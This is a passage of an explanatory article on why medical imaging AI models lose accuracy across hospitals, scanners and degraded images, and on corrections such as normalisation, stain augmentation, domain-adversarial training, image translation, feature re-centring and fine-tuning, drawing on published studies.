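A small hospital shouldn't expect the same benefit from 30,000 images. Only the number of images in the earlier training stage varied. The classifier on top always had the same very large labelled set, drawn from a pool of about 1.5 million of the clinic's X-rays. Training also ran longer on the larger sets, about 41 hours for the largest and 20 minutes for the smallest, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing rather than the extra images.

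Lau, Szyjut and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Center Dataset and Benchmark for SYNTAX Segmentation of Coronary Angiograms*, avoided that problem by giving every network the same number of training steps. A coronary angiogram is an X-ray of the heart's arteries filled with dye, and the task was to outline and name each segment. The dataset has 645 labelled frames from 106 patients at five centres. They trained the networks on between 20% and 100% of the training set, and every network was still improving when the full set was used. The best network needed only half the training images to match most of the others trained on all of them.

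More data would help here, but the developer should look for new patients, not just more frames of the same ones. Three rare artery segments had no labelled examples. All the angiograms came from one type of Siemens machine, so the upward curve can't show how the networks would perform on another make.

Unlabelled images can partly make up for a shortage of labelled ones, and they are much cheaper to collect. In *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on 361,663 head CT scans from one New York hospital system without using any diagnoses. They then trained it on labelled scans to detect ten conditions, including bleeding, tumours and dementia. The model's average AUC was 0.852, compared with 0.734 for the same type of network without pretraining, even though both were trained on over 200,000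 labelled scans. On most test sets, results improved steadily as the share of scans used for pretraining rose from 10% to 30% to 100%. On the smallest test set, the improvement came almost entirely between 30% and 100%.

For the final, labelled stage, the number of diseased patients seems to matter more than the number of scans. On a public collection of scans with and without bleeding, training on 256 positive and 256 negative scans per condition gave results close to those from the full training set, which was at least 16 times as large. But when Zhu and colleagues trained the model further on 1,120 scans from centres in India, it did worse than the version trained only in New York. Its performance fell most for two types of bleeding with few cases. A clinic with 1,000 scans and 12 cases of a disease probably has too little data to retrain a model for that disease.

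Before collecting more images, a developer can train the model on images from a quarter, half and all of the existing patients, and plot its accuracy at the home site and the new site separately. If both curves are still rising, more images of the same kind should help. If accuracy has levelled off at the home site and is much lower at the new site, the model lacks something other than more of these images.

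### Too few kinds of device and site

More images from one hospital can make a model worse elsewhere. Ilse and colleagues also tested their models on VinDR, a public collection of 9,000 chest X-rays from outside the Mayo Clinic. After training on the clinic's 3.5 million images, MedImageInsight's average score rose from 52.0 to 58.9, but RAD-DINO's fell from 60.2 to 57.7. The researchers suspect that RAD-DINO's original training images resembled VinDR more closely, and that the new training overwrote some of what it had learned. The VinDR test set had only about 900 images, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

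The Mayo Clinic's X-rays came from machines by 19 manufacturers, so a wide range of equipment did not prevent this. One institution can still have its own protocols, patient population and reporting habits. In this case, 87% of the patients were white.

A theorem that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 sets a limit on how badly a model can do at a new site. In symbols, for a model *h*, an old site *S* and a new site *T*,

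ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*D*(*S*, *T*) + λ

The term ε_S(*h*) is the model's error rate at the old site, and ε_T(*h*) is its error rate at the new one. The distance *D* measures how different the two sites' images are for models of this type. Two such models may disagree more often at one site than at the other, and ½*D* is the largest such difference over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model of this type can achieve on the two sites.

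Suppose the three terms are 8%, 10% and 5%. The error at the new site is at most 23%. Unlimited data from the old site could reduce the first term to zero, but the limit would still be 15%. Training images from the new site reduce the second term by bringing the training mixture closer to the new images. Neither kind of data reduces the third term, λ. It is large when no single model can do well at both sites, either because their doctors label the same image differently or because one site's images don't contain the evidence of disease.

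The theorem gives a worst case, and the true error can be far below it. Nobody can compute *D* exactly for a large neural network, so researchers estimate it from how easily a classifier can tell the two sites apart. That estimate can mislead. Pritha and colleagues found that the features that best identified a liver scanner were not the ones that failed most on an unfamiliar scanner.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, use this kind of reasoning to explain why a larger training set can be a worse one. Suppose a developer has 2,000 images at a distance of 0.1 from the new site's images, and adds 8,000 from a hospital at a distance of 0.5. If distances average in proportion to the number of images, the new distance is

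0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42

The training set is five times as large but about four times as far from the patients the model will serve, so whether the model improves depends on which change matters more. Shen and colleagues, who studied intensive care records rather than images, found that adding records from one of eleven other hospitals did not reliably improve predictions for one hospital's patients. They suggest comparing a small sample from each candidate hospital with local data and adding data from the most similar hospital first.

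Few imaging experiments separate the effect of new sites from that of more images. Lau and colleagues trained networks on four of their five centres and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each centre in turn. The best network's overlap score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.380 on the centre with the most frames and between 0.458 and 0.539 on the others. Leaving out the largest centre cut the training set to 279 frames, compared with 497 to 634 in the other four tests. The low score could come from unfamiliar images or from too few training frames, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge. They could find out by training on 279 frames drawn from all five centres and testing on other patients from the largest one.

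Guo and colleagues tested the effect of more varied training data more directly by adding a second manufacturer's images, which made up 10% to 50% of the training set. This made little difference for lung and kidney CT, where switching manufacturers had done little harm to performance. For prostate MRI, it clearly helped in one direction of the switch between manufacturers.

The paper is inconsistent about which network generalised poorly. In the main table, the network trained on Siemens scans fell to chance on other makes, but according to the appendix that network generalised well and the one trained on the other makes needed the extra images. The labels may be swapped in one of the two places. Either way, a network with a large performance gap between manufacturers improved when it was trained on scans from the missing manufacturer. When the second manufacturer had too few images to reach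 the target share, the researchers repeated some of them, so a modest number of different scans may be enough.

Artificially varying the training images is less dependable. Guo and colleagues also added random noise to them at ten strengths. No strength improved results on the other manufacturer's scans, and the noise made results worse on both manufacturers' images.

The noise may have been too strong. The researchers had rescaled every image to have a standard deviation of 1, and the weakest noise had the same standard deviation. If they added the noise after rescaling, even the weakest was as strong as the image. Artificial changes work better when they copy what the new device does. Stenhede and Ranjbar, for example, recovered almost all of the lost accuracy by training on heart ultrasound with one manufacturer's filter.

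### When the hospital predicts the disease

Adding data from a second hospital can also teach a model to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's.

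A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two combined. But ranking X-rays only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861, because about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without it. The network could easily learn this shortcut, since a similar network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from either one.

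The AUC within each hospital shows how little the network learned about pneumonia from the pooled data. None of the training images came from Indiana University's hospitals.

| Training images | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at the NIH | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH only | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals gave almost the same result at Mount Sinai as training on Mount Sinai alone, and a slightly lower result at the NIH. Most of the apparent gain to 0.931 therefore came from the model telling the hospitals apart.

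The pooled network's score dropped from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but 0.815 was still higher than the score of either single-hospital network there. Only 39 of Indiana's X-rays showed pneumonia, so that advantage may be luck, but the result gives no sign that pooling harmed the network at the new site. Anyone who relied on the 0.931 to predict its performance there would have been misled.

Zech and colleagues then controlled the number of images. They drew groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital, kept the combined pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the network did better on the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

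Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, looked for the same problem in four large public collections of chest X-rays. They trained a network on one hospital's images to recognise one of nine labels, then added a second hospital's images and trained again. For each network, they measured accuracy separately for ill and healthy people at each of the two hospitals and recorded the lowest of the four figures, the *worst-group accuracy*. An average would hide the errors of a model that did well at one hospital by misclassifying ill patients at the other.

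Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (44%). This happened even though two of the four groups came from that hospital, so its images made the training set more like the test set. When the researchers discarded images at random to keep the training set the same size, adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of comparisons. Some of the benefit in the original experiment therefore came only from having more images.

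Suppose hospital A has far more pneumonia than hospital B. A network that labels every patient from A ill and every patient from B healthy will be right about A's ill patients and B's healthy ones, but wrong about the rest. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the groups this shortcut gets right and fell for the groups it gets wrong. The source of an image was easy to detect, since a network could separate two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the middle of the image.

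Some of the lost performance might be recoverable without new data. If the shortcut adds about the same amount to every score from hospital A, a separate threshold for each hospital would recover much of the loss. Thresholds can't help a new hospital whose X-rays resemble A's for reasons unrelated to pneumonia.

Compton and colleagues tried to break the link by *balancing*, which means discarding images of healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals have the same share of ill patients. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had hurt, balancing improved the result 45 times, but training on both hospitals then beat training on one alone in only 33 of those. In the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it threw away useful images. Collecting the missing patients is better than discarding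 the ones a developer has. If the ward's portable machine has photographed only sick people, the developer needs portable X-rays of healthy people.

Newer and larger models face the same risk. In Zhu and colleagues' head CT data, patients scanned on Toshiba machines had higher rates of all ten conditions than those scanned on Siemens machines, and the model's internal features separated scans from the two makes. After training for each diagnosis, the model did about equally well on both, with a slightly higher AUC on Toshiba scans for some conditions. This is reassuring for this hospital system, but a test with similar patients on both makes would be stronger evidence.

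Extra labels can create a shortcut too. When Ilse and colleagues gave MedImageInsight labels for which X-rays showed tubes and lines, it got better at recognising an enlarged heart in the VinDR images. They point out that tubes are associated with severe illness, so the model may have been using them as a stand-in for disease. The improvement did not appear in the Mayo Clinic's much larger test set.

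### Evidence missing from the image

If an image doesn't contain the evidence of disease, neither volume nor variety will help. A result from information theory, the *data processing inequality*, makes this precise. Suppose that a patient's disease *Y* affects the signal *X* that reaches the detector, that the machine turns the signal into a stored image *X′*, and that the model computes a score *Z* from that image alone. Then

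*I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X′*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

Here *I*(*Y*; *Z*) is the *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the score reduces uncertainty about the disease. Each step can lose information about the disease but can't add any. Training data affects only the last step, from the stored image to the score, so more of it can bring *I*(*Y*; *Z*) closer to *I*(*Y*; *X′*) but not above it.

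In X-ray imaging, for example, the *detectability index*, *d′*, measures how well the best possible reader could distinguish images with a lesion from images without one. It is the distance between the reader's average scores for the two groups, in standard deviations. If photon noise is the only thing hiding the lesion, *d′* is proportional to the square root of the dose, because a count of *n* photons varies at random by about √*n*. A lesion with a *d′* of 3 at full dose therefore has a *d′* of 3/√2, or about 2.12, at half dose.

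The best possible AUC is Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. This is Φ(2.12), or 0.98, at full dose and Φ(1.5), or 0.93, at half dose.

| Dose | *d′* | Best possible AUC | Best possible sensitivity at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.00 | 0.98 | 96% |
| Half | 2.12 | 0.93 | 80% |
| A quarter | 1.50 | 0.86 | 59% |

A model trained on 1,000 half-dose images might reach an AUC of 0.85, and one trained on a million might reach 0.93, but no training set will bring it to 0.94. At 90% specificity, the model will miss at least 20 in every 100 lesions on half-dose images, compared with 4 at full dose.

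In real images, overlapping tissue also hides lesions, whatever the dose. When tissue is the main obstacle, the loss from halving the dose may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. At very low doses, the detector's electronic noise makes the loss larger. A developer can estimate the ceiling by adding realistic noise to good images, training on larger and larger sets of them, and seeing where accuracy levels off. Makino and colleagues did something similar with blur, and found that retraining recovered the loss on masses but little of the loss on calcium specks.

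The developer's own software can remove detail from the images. Zhu and colleagues shrank every head CT to 96 points a side, so each point covered about 2 mm of the patient in each direction. They suggest that a finer grid might improve the detection of thin layers of blood around the brain. Training on more scans shrunk to this size can't restore the missing detail. But the hospital's archive still has the originals, so this loss is much easier to repair than one caused by a low radiation dose.

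Radiologists and networks do better on poor images when they have seen many of them, because experience teaches them what lesions and normal anatomy look like. The ceiling in the table already assumes a reader who knows all of that, so this knowledge can bring a model closer to the ceiling but not above it. A model that starts far below the ceiling can improve so much that it seems to be recovering lost detail.

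With more data, a model can also learn to use signs that people overlook. Blur may wipe out one sign of a disease and leave another, fainter one spread across the image. Roa and colleagues' networks estimated people's age from retinal photographs to within about three years, so images hold more information than the features doctors look for. A developer who finds such a sign still has to check that it isn't a shortcut.

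Knowledge of what is typical also has a drawback. When an image contains little useful information, a model predicts whatever was most common in its training data, which for a rare disease is "healthy". The software that lost the brain lesion in Delfino and colleagues' study made a similar mistake.

Only new information about the patient raises the ceiling. If two sources have independent errors, their detectability indexes combine as √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²). Two separate half-dose images of the same lesion, each with a *d′* of 2.12, therefore have a combined *d′* of 3, the same as one full-dose image at the same total dose. Adding a blood test or risk score with a *d′* of 1, which has an AUC of 0.76 alone, would raise the half-dose ceiling from an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95.

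A second view from another angle can be more useful than a repeat, because tissue that covers the lesion in one view may not cover it in the other. An earlier scan helps to distinguish a new shadow from one that has been there for years. Ilse and colleagues gave their report-writing models the side view, the previous X-ray and the previous report along with the current image. Lau and colleagues' collection includes about 29,000 unlabelled frames from the same angiogram sequences, and a vessel that is faint in one frame may be clear a moment later as the dye moves, but the networks they tested processed one frame at a time.

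Developers can't train a model to use additional information about each patient unless their training set includes it. When images are poor, they may gain more from collecting this information than from adding more patients.

General-purpose AI models have been trained on far more pictures than any hospital owns, but there is little evidence on how they handle degraded medical images. The 2026 test with specks added to mammograms measured how they graded image quality, not how well they found disease. To learn whether the model diagnoses poor images well, the clinic would have to degrade images by a known amount and test the model on them.

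### Labels made from poor images

Poor images can also make the labels wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 dim retinal photographs come from people with retinopathy, but the grader can see the disease in only 60 of them. The grader will label the other 40 healthy. A model that learned to copy the grader perfectly would find 60% of the true cases, whether it was trained on 1,000 photographs labelled this way or 10,000.

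The test results would hide the problem. If the same grader labels the test photographs, the model's measured sensitivity is 100%.

Random labeling mistakes do much less damage. If a tired grader mislabels 5% of photographs regardless of what they show, a network trained on enough photographs largely averages out the errors. But in the dim photographs, the grader always misses the same kind of case, and the network can learn that pattern as easily as any other.

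Large collections often rely on labels that were not made for training. Ilse and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general AI model, to extract findings from radiologists' reports. They suspect that errors from disagreement between radiologists, mistakes in the original reports and mistakes in the extraction explain the low scores for several findings. For bronchial wall thickening, the average precision was only 10.3 with the published MedImageInsight and 12.6 after training on 3.5 million more images with their reports.

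Average precision tends to be low for rare findings, and only 0.60% of the X-rays had wall thickening. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because hernias were nearly as rare, at 0.81%, and the published model scored 65.1 on them. Wall thickening is subtle, so radiologists may disagree about it or leave it out of the report. Another few million X-rays with the same kind of report would not fix that.

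Zhu and colleagues took their New York labels from diagnosis codes and prescriptions recorded around the time of the scan. Their model had a higher AUC for bleeding on the public collection, which specialist radiologists had labelled, than on the New York hospitals' patients. They suggest that better labels explain the difference, though the patients differed too. Errors in test labels make a good model look worse than it is, so a developer who sees a low score should check the labels before collecting more scans.

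Pooling data from hospitals that label differently creates another problem. In Zech and colleagues' study, Mount Sinai's labels came from software trained on 405 hand-labelled reports, the NIH's came from another program, and people labelled the Indiana X-rays by reading the reports. Some of the gap between pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore reflect what each system labelled as pneumonia. These differences increase λ in the theorem, and the remedy is to agree on a definition and relabel the data.

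The best label for a poor image comes from a better examination of the same patient, such as a CT scan for a chest X-ray or a biopsy for a mammogram. For retinal photographs, Piyasena and colleagues photographed the same eyes before and after dilating the pupils. With pairs like these, a developer can label the dim photograph with the diagnosis from the clear one.

Training on such pairs also helps show whether the images contain the evidence, as retraining on blurred mammograms did for Makino and colleagues. If accuracy stays low however many pairs the developer adds, the clinic needs eye drops or a better camera. A few hundred pairs kept out of the training set would also give the clinic a test that doesn't repeat the grader's mistakes.

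## Correcting the images or the model

If images from a new site look different but still contain the evidence of disease, a developer can often correct the images or adjust the model without building a new training set. Some methods need nothing from the new site, some need a batch of its routine images, and others need images with confirmed diagnoses. Confirming diagnoses takes the most work, so it makes sense to try the other methods first.

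### Normalising the images

*Normalisation* puts every image on a common scale before it enters the model, and it needs nothing from the new site. The simplest version subtracts the image's average brightness from each pixel and divides by the standard deviation. This removes overall differences in brightness and contrast, but the black background lowers the average. A small breast leaves more background in a mammogram, so its tissue comes out brighter than the same tissue in a large breast.

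*Histogram matching* corrects the whole range of brightness in an image. For a mammogram, software outlines the breast, ranks the pixels inside it from darkest to brightest, and gives each one the value at the same rank in a reference image. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) used this method to prepare mammograms for a network that grades breast density. On two outside collections, it worked significantly better than two kinds of training meant to make a network robust to differences between sites.

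Matching keeps pixels in the same order of brightness, which preserves the pattern of the tissue. But if software matched every breast to the same image, fatty and dense breasts would end up with the same share of bright pixels, even though that share is much of what distinguishes them. Fitting one curve per scanner, using images from many patients, is safer.

Stain normalisation does a similar job for tissue slides. A pixel's optical density is −log₁₀ of the share of light it lets through, so a pixel that lets through a tenth has a density of 1 and one that lets through a hundredth has a density of 2. Density rises in proportion to the amount of dye. For each colour channel *c*,

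OD_c = *h* × H_c + *e* × E_c

Here *h* and *e* are the amounts of blue-purple and pink dye in the pixel, and H_c and E_c measure how strongly each dye absorbs that colour. The software estimates H and E for the slide, solves for *h* and *e* in every pixel, and recalculates the colours using the H and E of a reference slide.

Colour correction adjusts for differences in dyes but not in scanner optics, resolution or file compression, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out. It can also remove colour that matters for the diagnosis. In *SCORPION*, a collection of images from five scanners, the average and spread of each colour overlapped substantially between scanners, yet a network trained on everyday photographs produced features that easily separated the scanners. Matching the average colours would therefore have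 left most of the differences the network detected.

### Simulating variation during training

A developer can also prepare the model for unfamiliar devices by randomly altering the training images. Software changes an image's brightness, contrast, sharpness or colour each time it is used in training, but keeps the label the same. Features that change with these alterations stop predicting the label, so the model learns to rely on other features.

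The altered images don't have to look realistic. MRI brightness has no fixed physical meaning, so *Intensity augmentation for domain transfer of whole breast segmentation in MRI* (2019) proposed changing it until the scans looked unnatural, while keeping every shape intact because shape is what matters for tasks such as outlining the breast. For tissue slides, the software can separate the two dyes as above, multiply the amount of each by a random factor and recombine them.

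*Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 methods for making models robust, using three pathology tasks and 7,560 training runs. Randomly varying the stain was one of the most consistent methods, ahead of many that were more complicated.

Simulation prepares a network only for the changes the developer thought to simulate. In a blood-cell study by Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, artificial changes to the stain barely affected one model's results, but its performance collapsed on images from a real scanner.

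### Training rules that penalise site-specific features

If a developer has images from several sites, training can discourage the network from using features that work at only one. In *domain-adversarial training*, a small second network is trained to identify the scanner from the main network's features. The developer trains the main network to predict the disease while making the second network fail. *Domain Adversarial RetinaNet as a Reference Algorithm* (2021) used this method to find dividing cells on tissue slides. The method improved results on unfamiliar scanners without much change on familiar ones.

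A rule called Fish, from *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), compares the adjustments that each site's images call for. These adjustments form the *gradient*, a list with one number for each weight in the network. For two sites, A and B, Fish tries to minimise

*L* − γ (*G*_A · *G*_B)

where *L* is the average error, *G*_A and *G*_B are the two gradients, and γ sets the strength of the rule. The dot multiplies the gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If the gradients for two weights are (2, 3) at site A and (2, −3) at site B, the product is 4 − 9 = −5. Both sites agree about the first weight, but a change to the second that helps one site harms the other. Fish steers the network towards weights where the product is high. As *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) explains, a related rule called Fishr instead makes the gradients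 of individual images vary by similar amounts at each site.

A 2026 article in the Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine compared six such rules with ordinary training, each time leaving out one group of images and then testing on it. Yesil Science's *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (2026), a summary on a medical AI website, reports that Fish was best at grading how aggressive prostate cancers were on MRI. Its average AUC on the left-out images was 0.678, compared with 0.613 for ordinary training, a statistically significant difference. The rules brought similar improvements in judging breast density on mammograms.

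The gain is real but small in practice. For a yes-or-no test with normally distributed scores and 90% specificity, it would mean finding about one in four aggressive cancers instead of one in five. The models still did worse on unfamiliar scanners than on familiar ones. Some of that gap may come from differences between patients, which these rules can't be relied on to remove.

It is also unclear whether Fish works for the reason its inventors gave. They found that training with Fish left gradients from different sites in closer agreement than ordinary training did. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) found less agreement with Fish, on coloured digits and on pictures in different artistic styles, and no significant improvement in results. A developer should compare any such rule with ordinary training on a site left out of training before relying on it.

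### Translating images from the new site

A developer can use unlabelled images from the new site to train a second network that makes the site's images look like those the model was trained on. In 2024, Li, Liu and colleagues did this for prostate MRI, using data from 5,150 patients at nine centres. Part of a prostate MRI examination measures how freely water moves through the tissue, and a setting called the *b-value* controls how strongly the scan responds to that movement. Hospitals choose different b-values, so image contrast varies between them.

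The translating network takes the new images and their b-values and produces versions in the reference style, which the existing cancer detector analyzes without retraining. With the translated images, the detector's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.79 overall, and from 0.49 to 0.76 for some unfamiliar settings.

Since translating the images recovered so much of the model's performance, the original scans must have contained the evidence. Even a fall to chance level can come from a change in the images' appearance. According to RSNA's *Prostate Lesion Detection Using Multisite Biparametric MRI Datasets*, a guide to the method, the network identifies a scan's style only by its b-values. It may not correct other differences, such as field strength.

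Avci and colleagues built a more general translator for brain MRI. It splits each scan into a map of the anatomy and a code for the contrast, then combines the map with the contrast of another scanner. They tested it on volunteers who had been scanned on more than one scanner. Translation removed much of the information that identified the scanner but kept the signs of ageing. A classifier identified the site of 79% of the original scans but only 42% of the translated ones, while the error in estimating a person's age from the scan hardly changed (8.80 and 8.89 years).

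The effect on diagnosis was less clear. A classifier for Alzheimer's disease trained on Siemens scans and tested on GE scans had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.65 with the anatomy maps and 0.60 with the original scans, a difference that could be due to chance.

Translators can also fail at unfamiliar sites. Avci and colleagues compared theirs with two others, HACA3 and TUMSyn, by checking whether a program outlined the same brain structures on translated and real scans. On hospital scans, the overlap was 0.78 for theirs, 0.70 for HACA3 and 0.38 for TUMSyn. On a research collection used to train HACA3 and TUMSyn, all three scored between 0.88 and 0.90. HACA3 sometimes produced implausible tissue brightness, and TUMSyn often smoothed the scans too much. At several sites, a program that outlines small white matter lesions did much worse on their translated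 scans than on the originals.

### Re-centring the features

A developer can also correct the features instead of the images. Features are the numbers that the network calculates from each image before it produces a score. The developer finds the average and spread of each feature over a batch of new images, then shifts and rescales the feature to match its average and spread in the training images. This needs no labels, but it assumes that the batch has a similar mix of patients to the training set.

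Sharma and Tapadiva tested this on white blood cells. They kept 15 models *frozen* (with their weights unchanged), including blood, pathology and general-purpose foundation models, and trained a simple classifier on each one's features to recognise five cell types. The average F1 across cell types was at least 0.98 for every model on images from the original collection, but 34% to 72% lower on three other collections from different microscopes and laboratories.

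| Model | Original collection | Collection from a Munich laboratory | Rank of 15 in Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | 0.994 | 0.704 | 1 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.991 | 0.650 | 3 |
| DinoBloom-L | 0.997 | 0.552 | 10 |
| Phikon | 0.995 | 0.410 | 14 |

The most accurate model on the original collection ranked tenth on the Munich images, so accuracy on the original collection is a poor guide to choosing a foundation model. The original scores may also be too high because Sharma and Tapadiva split that collection by image, not by patient. The collections contain cells from different people, so the drops in accuracy can't be attributed to the microscopes alone.

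Re-centring helped when the new batch had equal numbers of each cell type. But it lowered the F1 by 0.07 to 0.08 when the mix was realistic, since most white cells in a normal blood sample are neutrophils.

An invented example with one feature and two cell types shows why. At the training site, neutrophils average 0 and lymphocytes 10, each with a standard deviation of 2, and the classifier calls anything above 5 a lymphocyte. The training set had equal numbers of each, so its average was 5. A new microscope adds 3 to every cell's value, and 90% of the cells in the new batch are neutrophils. The batch average is 4, so matching it to the training average adds 1 to every value, when the right correction is to subtract 3.

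| Correction | Neutrophil average | Neutrophils misread as lymphocytes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 16% |
| Match the overall average | 4 | 31% |
| Sort the cells with the old classifier, then give both types equal weight | 2.3 | 9% |
| Subtract exactly 3 | 0 | Under 1% |

Sharma and Tapadiva recommend the method in the third row, with batches of more than 32 cells. It raised the average F1 in all 18 combinations of collection and cell mix they tried, by 0.059 on average. This recovered only a small part of what the models had lost, partly because the old classifier sorts some cells wrongly to begin with.

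### Fine-tuning pathology foundation models

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted one foundation model's features for 225 pieces of the same tissue on several scanners. Each scanner's cloud of points had much the same shape, and the clouds differed mostly by a near-constant offset. This at first suggested that a simple shift could correct for scanner differences in pathology.

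Correcting for such an offset removes only part of the difference. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, estimated the shift for each region of a slide from other regions of that slide, using a rule learned from the same slides scanned on two scanners. Removing this shift reduced the distance between the scanners' features by 16.3% to 38.5%.

Filiot and colleagues suggest that the scanner affects processing deep inside the network, where a correction at the end can't change it. They used features from successive layers of a model to find the same piece of tissue in images from another scanner. The original model's features worked well only in the last few layers. After fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), they worked well about eight layers earlier, and the score at the last layer rose from 0.91 to 0.99 out of 1. This evidence is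 indirect, because they didn't test a feature correction on the same task.

Their paper doesn't describe how they did the fine-tuning. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, from November 2026, does describe a method, called SPECTRA, that needs no diagnoses and no images from the new site. It uses a public set of tissue samples that researchers had stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. The training repeats these steps:

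1. Pick two combinations of stain and scanner, and the same 900 places in the tissue from each.
2. Take one place in the first combination and have the model compare its features with those of all 900 places in the second.
3. Adjust the model so that the matching place becomes more similar and the others less so.

All 900 candidates have the same stain and come from the same scanner, so recognising the scanner doesn't help the model find the match. The developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains added components, called adapters, that amount to less than 5% of the model's size.

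Both groups measured the results with a *robustness index*. For each image, it looks at the images with the most similar features and counts those that show the same kind of tissue from another hospital (*SO*) and those that show different tissue from the same hospital (*OS*):

RI = *SO* / (*SO* + *OS*)

An index near 1 means that the model groups images by tissue, and one near 0 means that it groups them by hospital. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.72 to 0.87 across Filiot and colleagues' ten models, and raised one of them, Phikon-v2, from 0.47 to 0.81. SPECTRA raised the index for all seven of its models, by 0.048 to 0.366, but it also used the index to decide when to stop training, which inflates its results somewhat.

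Fine-tuning didn't make the models worse at other tasks overall, but the gains were much smaller. In Filiot and colleagues' tests, the average score on whole-slide tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100. Some of the SPECTRA models' confidence estimates became less reliable. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't measure whether a diagnosis holds up on a new scanner. A laboratory considering one of these models should still scan some of its slides on two machines and compare the final scores.

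### Fine-tuning with labelled images

If the clinic has images with confirmed diagnoses, the developer can fine-tune the model on them. Training starts from the existing weights and changes them in small steps, so the model keeps most of what it has learned. With few images, the developer usually freezes most of the network and trains only the last layers or small adapters.

*Prostate Cancer Detection with Minimal MRI Data*, a 2025 trade report, describes fine-tuning a prostate MRI model on as few as 20 local cases. Twenty cases may be enough to adjust a model, but testing it takes many more patients, all left out of the fine-tuning.

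Labelled images from a new site don't guarantee a better result. Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2022), in *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography*, trained a network to find masses without any images from the new sites. It did better than models adapted by transfer learning, a form of fine-tuning, in four of five datasets. Fine-tuning on a small local set can even make a model worse, as happened with Zhu and colleagues' head CT model.

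When only the scores have shifted, a new threshold is enough. *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets* (2025) cites a study in which commercial mammography programs often needed local calibration after equipment changes.

The model's confidence may need correcting too. In the blood-cell study, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.004 on the original collection and 0.35 on the others, so the classifiers often gave wrong answers with high confidence. *Temperature scaling* divides the raw scores by a number, *T*, before turning them into probabilities. If there are two possible cell types and one's raw score is 3 points higher, the model's confidence in it is 95%. With a *T* of 3, that falls to 73%.

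Choosing *T* with labelled cells from the original collection reduced the gap only to 0.32, while using labelled cells from each new collection reduced it to 0.07. The correction lowers the model's confidence in its wrong answers but doesn't change any of them.

### When harmonisation erases real differences

*Harmonisation* means processing images or features from different devices to make them comparable. It can remove differences between patients along with those between devices.

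Suppose the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks with age and in Alzheimer's disease, averages 4.0 ml at hospital A, where most patients are in their forties, and 3.4 ml at hospital B, where most are in their seventies. Age accounts for 0.4 ml of the gap, and B's scanner measures 0.2 ml too low. Software that gives the two hospitals the same average adds 0.6 ml to every measurement at B. A patient there with a measurement of 2.6 ml is then recorded at 3.2 ml instead of the correct 2.8 ml, and looks much healthier than they are.

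Some harmonisation software can allow for age, but it can't separate the effect of age from that of the scanner if the hospitals' patients barely overlap in age. Scanning a few of the same people at both hospitals would measure the 0.2 ml directly.

Domain-adversarial training carries the same risk. If one scanner serves the sickest patients, a network that removes all traces of the scanner from its features may also have to remove signs of the disease. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, warn that pushing too hard for features that are the same everywhere may suppress diagnostically important differences between patient groups. A developer can check for this by comparing sensitivity before and after the correction, separately for older and younger patients and for each stage of disease.

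### AI reconstruction and denoising

Some corrections happen inside the scanner, before the clinic's AI reader receives the image. In CT, a neural network, usually trained on low-dose scans paired with better ones, can clean up the finished picture, the raw measurements or both. Qurashi (2026) reports in *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that such software often reduces noise, gives images a more natural texture than older methods do, and makes radiologists more confident. At very low doses or strong settings, though, it can suppress faint findings or create structures that don't exist.

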